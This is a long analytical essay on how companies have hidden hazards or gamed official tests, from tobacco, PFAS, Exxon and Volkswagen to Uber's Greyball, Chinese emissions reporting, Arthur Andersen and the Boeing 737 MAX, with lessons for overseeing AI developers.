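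The companies' silence may also have affected the rules. In 1970 the FTC proposed to make tar and nicotine figures compulsory in advertising. The manufacturers offered to publish them voluntarily, and the agency suspended its proposal and never revived it. The agency might have demanded a different test if it had seen the 1967 memo, but no document proves that it would have. In 2002, three years into the government's lawsuit, Philip Morris asked for rules on the word "light" and for compulsory disclaimers. When the FTC withdrew its guidance, a commissioner accused the industry of using the agency's name to imply that the government endorsed the ratings (FTC, 2008).

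An AI developer could be in a similar position if it published accurate scores on a standard safety test while its own records showed that users routinely got around the safeguards. SB 53's ban on misleading statements can cover accurate figures, so the developer could have broken the law even if it ran the test correctly.

### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

PFAS are a family of chemicals that repel oil and water and persist in the environment and the human body. 3M manufactured one of them, PFOA, which DuPont called C8 and used to make Teflon. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compares 39 company documents, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published research of the time. The lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained the documents in litigation against DuPont.

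In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses. A 1970 memo described C8 as "highly toxic when inhaled and moderately toxic when ingested", and in 1979 DuPont's laboratory reported that two dogs had died after a single dose. Around 1980 the company asked exposed workers about their pregnancies. Two of their eight babies were born with eye defects, and one of them also had a single nostril.

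DuPont then moved women away from C8 and presented this as a precaution. An April 1981 document for employees said, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont." A lawyer could defend that statement because eight births are too few to establish a cause, but it omitted what an exposed worker planning to have a child would most have wanted to know.

Gaber and colleagues measure the delay before the public learned of the dangers in several ways:

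- **Forty years** separate the 1970 memo from the time when, by their account, the public health community knew as much.
- **More than thirty years** passed between the pregnancy survey and the first report in the medical literature of birth defects attributable to PFAS.
- **At least 21 years** passed between internal studies showing harm and comparable public findings.

The forty-year figure is the weakest. Independent researchers published a growing number of animal studies in the 1980s, and some warned late in the decade that PFOA might be a severe health risk. The public had no firm evidence of disease in people until 2011, but the 1970 memo contained none either. The 21-year figure is a more cautious estimate. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, a 2026 review, adds that 3M researchers had found PFAS in fish in the 1970s.

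Regulators had a right to some of this information. The 1976 Toxic Substances Control Act requires companies to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about substantial risks from their chemicals. The 1961 and 1970 findings came before that requirement, but the pregnancy survey came after it. The EPA acted in 2004, after a lawsuit by a landowner named Tennant had exposed DuPont's files. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects, less than 2% of one year's revenue from PFOA products. Injury claims by more than 3,500 people later cost $670.7 million, about forty times as much, but this was decades after the decisions that led to the claims.

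DuPont mostly used undramatic methods of delay. In 1978 its doctor found that workers near Teflon production were nearly four times as likely as other employees to have raised liver enzymes. The company had two laboratories check the samples. Their results followed the same trend, but they defined "normal" differently. DuPont used the more generous range and concluded that there was no conclusive evidence of a problem. In 1991 it decided that it did not need to notify the EPA because "no health hazards exist based on the information we have". By 2000 a local water utility was repeating to customers DuPont's assurance that the company's own exposure limits were safe. In 2006 a DuPont vice president wrote that the company needed the EPA to declare Teflon products safe, "like first thing tomorrow".

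The 1991 decision shows a weakness in any rule that requires a company to report only what it thinks is serious. State AI laws have the same weakness, since the developer first judges whether an event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

Gaber and colleagues concluded that the PFAS industry, unlike the cigarette companies, had acted "more by the production of silence than by the manufacture of doubt". Their collection of 39 documents is too small to support much of a contrast. They found no evidence in these documents that the companies paid for favorable research, yet their table lists a reassuring study of workers that 3M funded in 1996. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other internal documents that describe a strategy to "command the science" on PFAS.

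### Exxon's climate projections

Journalists uncovered Exxon's internal memos about global warming in 2015 without a lawsuit, and ExxonMobil later put some files online. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers. They found 16 temperature projections made between 1977 and 2003, 12 of them from models that Exxon scientists had built or run, usually with academics.

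They then compared the projections with observed warming, counting a projection as accurate if statistical uncertainty could explain any difference. For warming per decade, 10 of the 16 projections (63%) were accurate. Some were high and low versions of the same forecast, and counting each graph or table once gave 10 out of 12 (83%). Adjusting for differences between assumed and actual carbon dioxide levels gave 75% by either count.

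A vague forecast passes this kind of test more easily than a precise one, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores. A score of 100% means a perfect match, and zero means the forecast did no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's projections averaged 67%, against 69% for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. Exxon's scientists forecast average warming of 0.20°C per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of the academic and government projections.

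In public, the company's leaders dismissed climate models. In 1999 chief executive Lee Raymond said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called the models "not competent" in 2013. Exxon's scientists had estimated in the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2004 the company still said that scientific uncertainty limited anyone's ability to determine the human role in warming.

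ExxonMobil maintains that it has been falsely accused. Supran called the study "the nail-in-the-coffin" of that defense in a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). His claim is too strong when applied to concealment. Five of the 12 documents with projections were published papers, and if Exxon knew only as much as academic scientists, governments could have learned the same things from those scientists. Also, no one in 1982 could know which projections would turn out right.

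The case for misreporting is much stronger. It doesn't depend on hindsight, because Exxon's scientists stated their uncertainty at the time. Their uncertainty was only slightly larger than that of independent researchers (21% against 16%), and their estimates ruled out zero human-caused warming. Executives were free to disagree with their scientists, but they told the public that the science could not support conclusions those scientists had already drawn.

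Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs in climate lawsuits and supported campaigns to sell off oil company shares, and the Rockefeller Family Fund funded Supran and colleagues. A skeptic can repeat their calculations, which use public documents and temperature records, but would find it harder to check their choice of which executives' statements to quote.

### Techniques of concealment

The files from the three industries contain some of the same techniques, though not every company used all of them.

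| Technique | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | Philip Morris did not give the FTC its 1975 study | A duty to hand over test results, with penalties; whistleblowers |
| Selective publication | 3M published a 1980 study reporting no ill effects in exposed workers, while DuPont left its 1978 liver results unpublished | A public register of studies, completed before the results are known |
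| Sponsored science | Cigarette companies cited research that their lawyers had directed | Disclosure of who paid and who chose the question |
| Legal privilege | Cigarette companies withheld documents by claiming legal protection | A judge who reads the disputed documents |
| Attacks on critics | The Tobacco Institute tried to discredit scientists and health officials | Comparison with the company's own findings |

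Attacks on researchers can continue long after the science is settled. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* accuses the tobacco industry's law firms of harassing Robert Proctor, a historian who studied how cigarette companies had manufactured doubt.

A company can use the first four techniques without lying, so laws against false statements address only part of the problem. An overseer also needs the power to demand results that a company has not volunteered. Exxon's conduct fits the table poorly because the company published much of its climate science and then contradicted it.

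### Detected-case bias

The tobacco and PFAS files are public because people suspected the companies of wrongdoing and went to court, and the Exxon files are public because journalists went looking. This creates detected-case bias, since only misconduct that came to light can be studied. The files are good evidence of how companies conceal things, but not of how many companies do it.

Suppose 100 companies each discover a serious hazard in a product, and 20 hide it while 80 report it. Lawsuits later open the files of ten companies that hid the hazard and two that reported it. A researcher who reads all the files will find concealment at ten of the twelve companies, or 83%, although the true rate is 20%. Now suppose 60 companies hid the hazard, but most hid it so well that lawsuits still opened the files of only ten of them, along with two companies that reported it. The researcher would have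 the same twelve sets of files, but the true rate would be 60%. The researcher could not tell the two cases apart by reading the files more carefully.

The bias also affects which techniques appear in the documents. Agreements made over the telephone leave less evidence than memos, and the Philip Morris executives who broke the preservation order may have removed some of the worst evidence. A company that never studies a hazard has no incriminating study to hand over. DuPont and Exxon look bad partly because they employed capable scientists who wrote down what they found. If lawsuits punish only companies that kept such records, other companies may learn to test less.

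Selection also occurs within a single company's files. Bilott was trying to win a case against DuPont, so he had little reason to preserve a memo in which a manager argued for telling the EPA everything. The 39 documents therefore can't show how often DuPont's managers chose to stay silent. Supran and colleagues reduced this problem by scoring every Exxon projection they could find, including the inaccurate ones, but they could only use documents that were already public.

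Old cases are overrepresented too, because litigation takes so long. In 2006 Kessler ordered the cigarette companies to publish corrections, but appeals delayed the advertisements until 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. A company that began hiding a hazard in 2024 would probably not appear in any archive yet. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, which may be too short for a dispute like the one over light cigarettes.

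None of this weakens the evidence about the particular companies, but three notorious cases can't show how common such conduct is across all industries. The fact that AI developers and cigarette companies both lobby and employ scientists doesn't mean they behave alike. The same caution applies to Boeing, whose internal messages about the 737 MAX became public after two crashes. Estimating how common corporate fraud is requires a way to count the companies that nobody caught.

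## Measurements that exposed cheating on tests and false reports

Investigators who cannot get a company's files can sometimes measure its product instead. They compare a figure the company reported, or the product's result in an official test, with an independent measurement the company did not expect. A large difference means that the official figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it does not reveal the cause. In the best-known case, regulators took about eighteen months to establish the cause.

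### How Volkswagen's software recognized a test

Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* includes a statement of facts that the company accepted as true.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a two-liter diesel for the United States, where strict new limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to take effect. Their supervisors realized that they could not build an engine that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers. But regulators tested cars in a predictable way. They put a car on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place, and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. The engineers designed software that worked as follows:

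1. It checked whether the car was following one of the published sequences.
2. If so, it ran the pollution controls in a "dyno mode" that met the limit.
3. If not, it used a "street mode" with much weaker controls, in which the car sometimes emitted about 35 times the limit.

The idea came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. In May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues that Audi's function existed only to beat the test and could "absolutely not be used" in its current form. Other engineers objected too, but that November a supervisor approved the software and told the meeting, in substance, not to get caught.

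By 2012, parts were failing in some cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in street mode, and they made it check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since drivers don't steer during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance and told the customers it was an improvement.

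### The road tests and the company's explanations

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results for five routes in California, including highways, city streets and a mountain road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and another, with a different type of pollution control, emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Yet both cars passed in the state's laboratory, emitting roughly half the limit or less. The researchers began the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones, so the comparison favored Volkswagen.

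The study cost about $69,000 and "serendipity played a major role", according to slides from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019). Volkswagen eventually agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine, $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and about $11 billion to compensate customers and offset the pollution.

Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014. Its engineers formed a task force to answer regulators' questions, and supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. In October 2014, employees told the California Air Resources Board that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference. The company also offered fixes that did not address the cause. The board ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions.

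Regulators then threatened to withhold the certification Volkswagen needed to sell its 2016 models. Supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting on 19 August 2015, but an employee disobeyed and revealed that some cars treated emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. On 3 September a supervisor admitted that Volkswagen had installed a "defeat device", the legal term for such software, but pretended to have only just learned of it.

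The EPA issued a public notice of violation on 18 September. According to its page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, emissions in normal driving were up to 40 times the standard. Days later Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The total for the United States was about 585,000 cars, according to the plea agreement, including some with a larger engine that Audi designed.

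Volkswagen's and Audi's statements about the larger engine show how little a regulator can rely on a company's answers. In March 2015, when California was already suspicious, Audi employees told the California board that this engine did not have the same problem, and the board approved it for sale the next day. On 2 November, two months after admitting that the smaller engine had forbidden software, Volkswagen still denied that the larger one did. Audi admitted it on 19 November.

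Exposing the truth took road tests, regulators' power to keep next year's cars off the market, and one employee who was willing to defy the company. The state laws on frontier AI do not require developers to get a model approved before release, so state regulators could not threaten to withhold approval.

### Uber's false app for inspectors

Like Volkswagen, Uber used software to detect oversight, but it identified inspectors rather than tests. In December 2014, the ride-hailing company began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits, and city officers tried to book rides so that they could enforce the rules. Uber had a tool called Greyball that identified officials in new markets by methods that included tracking their behavior in the app and tracing their credit cards, according to Fortune (2017). It then showed them a fake version of the app with "ghost cars" that would never pick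 them up.

The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials, and had denied 29 ride requests from the bureau's officers in two weeks. On 5 December, one official booked four rides outside a concert hall, and the driver canceled every time. The city described this in a court filing but did not learn the reason until March 2017, when The New York Times published an article based on documents and interviews from four current and former Uber employees. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, Uber's legal team had approved the Greyball tool.

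Drivers cancel for many innocent reasons, and the official had nothing to compare the four cancellations with. If a colleague had booked from the same corner, using a phone and card that Uber could not link to the city, the comparison might have exposed Greyball two years earlier.

The bureau's later inspections allowed such a comparison. From April 2015, its officers booked some cars through the app and also walked up to drivers waiting at the airport, where the app could not screen the officers. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the drivers booked through the app should have passed more often. The bureau found no marked difference and no other sign of Greyball after that April, though it acknowledged that this did not prove the tool was no longer in use. Uber banned the use of Greyball against regulators days after the Times article. Portland imposed no fines,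 as Fortune (2017) reported that September.

### Cleaner air on monitored days

Volkswagen and Uber are single cases, and both came to light partly by luck. Studies of whole populations partly avoid this problem because researchers measure everyone, including those nobody suspects.

Many American air-quality monitors run on only one day in six, and the EPA publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days.

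That gap is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends, but it was largest where the readings mattered most. Counties that break the annual standard face tighter controls on factories and can lose federal highway money. The gap was more than 7% in counties where pollution in the previous month had exceeded the level of that standard, and there was no gap in counties where the air had recently been far cleaner than the standard required.

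Few things other than the monitoring calendar repeat every six days, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Zou checked it anyway:

- Sites that measured pollution every day had no gap.
- More than 800 sites mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. They had no gap either.
- After 490 of the one-day-in-six sites closed, the gap at those places disappeared.

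The EPA judges counties rather than individual factories, so local governments also have a motive to game the schedule. When they expect bad air, they can issue warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou studied records from 346 areas and found that local governments were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. The timing affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can explain only part of the gap. Issuing a warning is also legal and good for people's health, whatever the motive. Some factories may also have cut production on monitored days. Large gaps were more common in areas with many makers of wood products, which often run below full capacity, but the satellite data cannot show which factories were responsible.

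### Chinese power plants' reports and satellite readings

Zou's monitors were accurate on the days they ran, but the accuracy of the readings that Chinese power plants supplied was in doubt. From the end of 2013, more than 14,000 Chinese firms had to upload hourly readings from monitors in their chimneys. In July 2014 the government cut the sulfur dioxide limit for existing coal-fired power plants from 400 milligrams per cubic meter to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted, populous "key regions".

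Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, examined the reports of 256 plants in four provinces. Reported SO2 concentrations fell by 13.9% on average after the deadline for meeting the tighter standards. To check the reports against satellite data, they used 35 plants that had few large neighbors, because the satellite cannot tell nearby chimneys apart.

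| New limit | Change the plants reported | Change in satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| 200 mg per cubic meter | −33% | −21% |
| 50 mg per cubic meter (key regions) | −51% | No detectable change |

The percentages are log points, which overstate large falls, so 51 means a drop of about 40%. The evidence for the key regions is also limited to 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants. The satellite's margin of error is about 20 points, which could hide a modest real improvement. But if the satellite had tracked the plants' reports as closely there as it did elsewhere, it would have shown a fall of about 33 points.

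False reporting is a plausible explanation. When plants in the key regions stopped sending data for a few weeks and then resumed, their reported compliance improved substantially. China had also historically punished falsified data less severely than excess pollution, so managers who could not meet the limit had a reason to falsify their data rather than report the excess. Plants could also have defeated the rule's purpose without false reporting, by moving production to dirtier units that had no monitors.

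However, many plants reported their own failures. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings that met the limit fell from 100% to about half once the stricter standard applied. Karplus and colleagues concluded that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was harder or more expensive.

### When a gap is evidence of cheating

A car can pollute more on the road than in a test without having software that detects the test. The third car in the West Virginia study came from another manufacturer and met the limit on most routes, but exceeded it about tenfold on the mountain road. An engine working hard uphill can produce more pollution than its controls can handle. Thompson and colleagues warned against drawing conclusions about any cars except the three they had tested.

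American law allows software to weaken a car's pollution controls in some cases, such as when this is necessary to protect the car from damage or an accident, but the manufacturer has to disclose and justify it. Two cars could therefore show the same gap between test and road emissions when only one of them breaks the law. Employees' emails and Volkswagen's own confession proved the company's intent.

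Choosing a fair comparison can also be difficult. When the West Virginia team tested two Fiat Chrysler diesels, the company objected that the EPA requires five laboratory procedures and that the team had compared its road results with only one of them. Its statement, published by Automotive Testing Technology International, also pointed out that a law firm suing the company seemed to have paid for the work. The company had an interest in discrediting the results, but road and laboratory conditions differ, and a researcher has to show that this difference cannot explain the gap between road and laboratory results.

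Some gaps, like the one for light cigarettes, come from choices that are neither accidents nor clear violations. For example, an AI developer can make a model look better by publishing only its best benchmark results. Whether this is cheating depends on what the developer knew and what it led people to believe.

### Tests that are harder to game

A company can easily game a check if it knows what the check will consist of, when it will happen or who will carry it out, or if it supplies the data itself. Each weakness needs a different remedy. Random test dates would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating, because the software recognized the test on any date. They would have helped against the pollution gap that Zou found, since nobody could have planned around them. Portland needed inspectors whom Uber could not identify, and China needed an instrument that the plants did not control.

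More frequent checks can also help. At sites that ran one day in three, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although some of these sites also showed signs of being open to gaming. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost $41,000 a year if it ran every day and $21,000 if it ran one day in six. Randomizing the dates would cost less, but the EPA chose a fixed cycle partly to avoid the administrative cost of a random one.

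Missing data matter too, because whoever runs a monitor can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou's *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* tests for this by checking whether monitors shut down on days when the local government has forecast bad air.

Better measurement can reduce misconduct as well as expose it. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of the rollout of air pollution monitors in China, found that real-time monitoring led officials to enforce the rules more against local firms and reduced pollution overall. But the people who run the monitors have to stay independent. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, found a clear drop in air pollution in Chinese cities around the time the cities signed contracts with the firms that ran their monitoring stations. The timing raises the suspicion that cities were paying for favorable readings.

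An overseer of AI developers could apply these lessons at fairly low cost by buying access to a model through ordinary accounts that the developer cannot link to the overseer, running its own versions of the developer's safety tests on unannounced dates, and comparing the results with the published risk summary. If the overseer used a known account, the developer could give that account stricter safeguards than other customers get, much as Uber gave inspectors a different app. The overseer would still need to find out why any results differed, because developers often update their models and filters after publishing results.

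Anonymous testing works only for models on sale. To inspect a model that a company uses only internally, an overseer needs legal power, and the company will then know who is testing it. Testing before release has a similar weakness. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve frontier models before release, based on experiments that the applicant designs to meet the regulator's requirements. The regulator would check the results, but an applicant that knows every experiment in advance can prepare the model for those experiments alone. Adding a few tests that the applicant has not seen would reduce that risk.

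### How much corporate fraud goes undetected

Satellites cannot detect false statements in a company's accounts, and counts of known frauds, like archives of company documents, suffer from detected-case bias. To avoid this bias, researchers need a group of companies that were scrutinized unusually closely for reasons unrelated to their honesty.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after an accounting scandal broke in late 2001 at the energy company Enron, which it had audited. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look for hidden problems, as did journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies. It counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between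 then and the end of 2003, so the companies could not have changed their behavior in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

In a simplified example, 100 of 1,000 former Andersen clients commit fraud, as do 100 of 1,000 other companies. Intense scrutiny exposes all 100 frauds among the Andersen clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposes 33 among the others. A researcher sees only the 100 and the 33. If the researcher assumes that both groups committed fraud at the same rate, ordinary scrutiny must catch about a third of frauds.

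The real figures follow the same pattern. The study's totals imply that 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct their accounts for more than clerical errors, compared with 117 of the 2,404 others (4.9%), about a third of the rate. The ratio was similar for frauds that auditors exposed, but those involved only seven Andersen clients and 14 others. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimated that ordinary scrutiny detects 33% of fraud (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

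They then used this rate to estimate how common fraud was. In an average year from 1998 to 2005, 3.4% of large public companies were committing securities fraud that was later detected. Dividing 3.4% by the detection rate of 0.33 gives an estimate that about 10% were committing fraud, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Two-thirds of those companies would have escaped detection.

The calculation assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies before the scandal, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or accounting manipulation from 1998 to 2000. The two groups also had similar rates of newly exposed misconduct from 2004 to 2006, after the extra attention had faded.

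The 10% estimate also assumes that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud among the former clients. It probably missed some, which would make the true rate higher. If it found only 80 of every 100 frauds, for example, the true rate would be nearly 13%.

The 10% figure also depends on combining different kinds of misconduct. The 33% detection rate comes from accounting problems, but the 3.4% covers all securities fraud, including cases where a company hid something else, such as price-fixing. For that broader category, the Andersen comparison gave a detection rate of 47%, which implies that about 7% of companies commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues preferred the lower detection rate because new auditors were unlikely to uncover price-fixing, so the 47% was probably too high. Their reasoning is sound, but "7% or more" is a safer summary than 10%.

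"Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and nobody proved intent. The estimate covers what large public companies told investors around 2000, so it cannot be converted into a rate at which AI developers mislead safety regulators. It does show that a clean record proves little when detection is weak. Arthur Andersen had signed the accounts of all 353 former clients, and Dyck and colleagues found no sign that its clients had been worse than those of its rivals. The problems that surfaced after it collapsed are therefore evidence of what ordinary audits miss when the company pays the auditor.

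## Delegated certification and paid auditors: inquiries and field experiments

Many of the people who check American aircraft makers' designs work for those makers, a closer relationship than Arthur Andersen had with the clients it audited.

### How Boeing employees came to certify Boeing's planes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of every American airliner. It does not have enough engineers to check every design fully, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do part of the work. These "authorized representatives" decide on the FAA's behalf whether a system meets the requirements, while the manufacturer pays their salaries. The FAA used to appoint them individually and deal with them directly. Under a program that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selects and manages them.

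There are good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know its planes better than anyone at the FAA, and flying became much safer during decades when the agency relied on manufacturers' employees. But in 2018 and 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the most detailed account of how the FAA approved the plane. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

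### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so repeatedly.

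On 29 October 2018 MCAS activated more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff. The same plane had malfunctioned in the same way the day before. That crew landed safely because a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut the stabilizer's power with two switches. Their captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned of the remedy. On 10 March 2019 MCAS activated four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after takeoff.

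### What Boeing's pilots hid from the FAA

Boeing originally meant MCAS to act only in rare high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to much lower speeds and let it move the stabilizer about four times as far. This mattered to the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided how much training pilots would need before flying the new plane. Boeing wanted that training to be short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required time in a simulator.

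Two of Boeing's technical pilots learned of the change around November 2016 and concealed it from the group, according to a Justice Department statement quoted in The Gate's *Boeing Charged With 737 Max Airplane Fraud Conspiracy*. The FAA therefore published its training document without any information about MCAS. Manuals and training materials for American airlines also omitted it, according to SWFI's *$2.5 BIL FINE*.

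Boeing also held back information it had no duty to share. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee argued that the law should require companies to disclose such results.

### The criminal case

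In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of defrauding the government, as Levin (2021) reported in *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*. According to AIN's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021), the criminal penalty was $243.6 million, less than a tenth of the total, while $1.77 billion went to airlines that had bought the 737 Max and $500 million to the heirs and relatives of the people killed in its crashes.

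Boeing admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department (*United States v. The Boeing Company*, 2021) that the two pilots had deceived the FAA group about the range of speeds at which part of the flight controls could operate. Prosecutors did not consider the misconduct pervasive or think senior managers had helped with it. The House committee, which looked at far more than this deception, described a "culture of concealment" at Boeing.

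The only person to stand trial was Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot. A jury acquitted him of fraud in March 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. The company's confession therefore doesn't establish who at Boeing knew what. A company may also admit to something in a settlement because a trial would cost it more.

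Prosecutors had promised to drop the charge against Boeing after three years if it kept to the agreement. In January 2024, days before that period ended, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The Justice Department later determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to create and enforce a proper compliance and ethics program. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

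In May 2025 prosecutors agreed to drop the case in return for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety. O'Connor dismissed the charge that November, although he disagreed that dismissal served the public interest. Relatives of the victims then turned to an appeals court. The new deal also let Boeing hire a compliance consultant instead of having an independent monitor. Boeing would therefore again pay the person checking on it, even though it had deceived its regulator and then broken its promise to reform.

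### How pressure reached the delegated engineers

Boeing was racing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo and tried to keep the MAX cheap and on schedule. The authorized representatives felt this pressure too. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The House committee found two occasions on which a representative might have alerted the FAA to MCAS. In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. A representative went along with the plan. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and sensor failure, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues dismissed some of these concerns or did not investigate them thoroughly,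 and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

The committee also documented cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's request, overruled the agency's own experts who had judged a Boeing design unsafe or in breach of the rules. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% believed it would not address safety concerns.

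The committee blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's weak oversight. Its best evidence is the decisions to overrule experts, in which officials granted a company's request over a safety objection. But not all of those decisions concerned the MAX, and a manager can overrule an engineer for good technical reasons. The survey results show how little the staff trusted their managers, but don't prove the staff were right in any particular case.

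### Separating delegation from deception

The FAA's own employees, not delegates, made the decision about pilot training, and Boeing's technical pilots misled them. Ending delegation would not have prevented this, since a company can lie to government employees too.

The 2016 warning is a better example of harm from delegation. The representative raised the concern with the company that wanted the plane finished, whereas an FAA engineer would normally have reported it to the FAA. Still, an FAA engineer might not have spotted the problem, and FAA managers might not have insisted on a safer design.

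The plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function involved both corporate evasion and regulatory capture. Boeing wanted to avoid attention, and a person who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed to help.

Poor communication inside the FAA made things worse, and neither delegation nor deception fully explains it. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the agency's flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not.

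Better disclosure to pilots might have saved the Lion Air flight, since the previous day's crew survived after someone told them which switches to use. Disclosure was not enough to save the Ethiopian flight, because the software still relied on one sensor even after the FAA had warned airlines about the danger and Boeing had told them that MCAS existed. An independent engineer with the power to reject that design could have protected both flights.

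Congress addressed both problems in a December 2020 law. The law kept delegation but required the FAA to approve individual representatives, allowed fines for supervisors who interfere with them, and made manufacturers disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Boeing's representatives worked for the company they checked. Credit rating agencies are separate firms, but the companies they rate also pay them. A rating indicates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. The largest agencies used to sell ratings to investors, but in the 1970s they began charging the issuers, the companies and banks that sell the debt. Financial regulators also used the ratings in their rules, for example to decide which debts a bank could treat as safe, so issuer-paid ratings became a form of delegated oversight.

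When issuers pay for ratings, they can ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and pay only for the rating they like best, a practice called "rating shopping". Suppose three agencies honestly estimate a security's chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%. If the issuer publishes only the first estimate, investors will think the security safer than the average estimate of 2% suggests. An agency that keeps losing customers this way also has a reason to relax its standards.

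Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans and other debts into securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and rating agencies gave the safest portions their top rating, AAA. A 2012 study of 916 CDOs by John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that, before April 2007, 91.2% of those rated AAA met only the rating agency's own default standard for AA, the next grade down. The agency had also often approved larger AAA portions than its main model implied, and the CDOs with larger adjustments to the model's figure later suffered worse downgrades.

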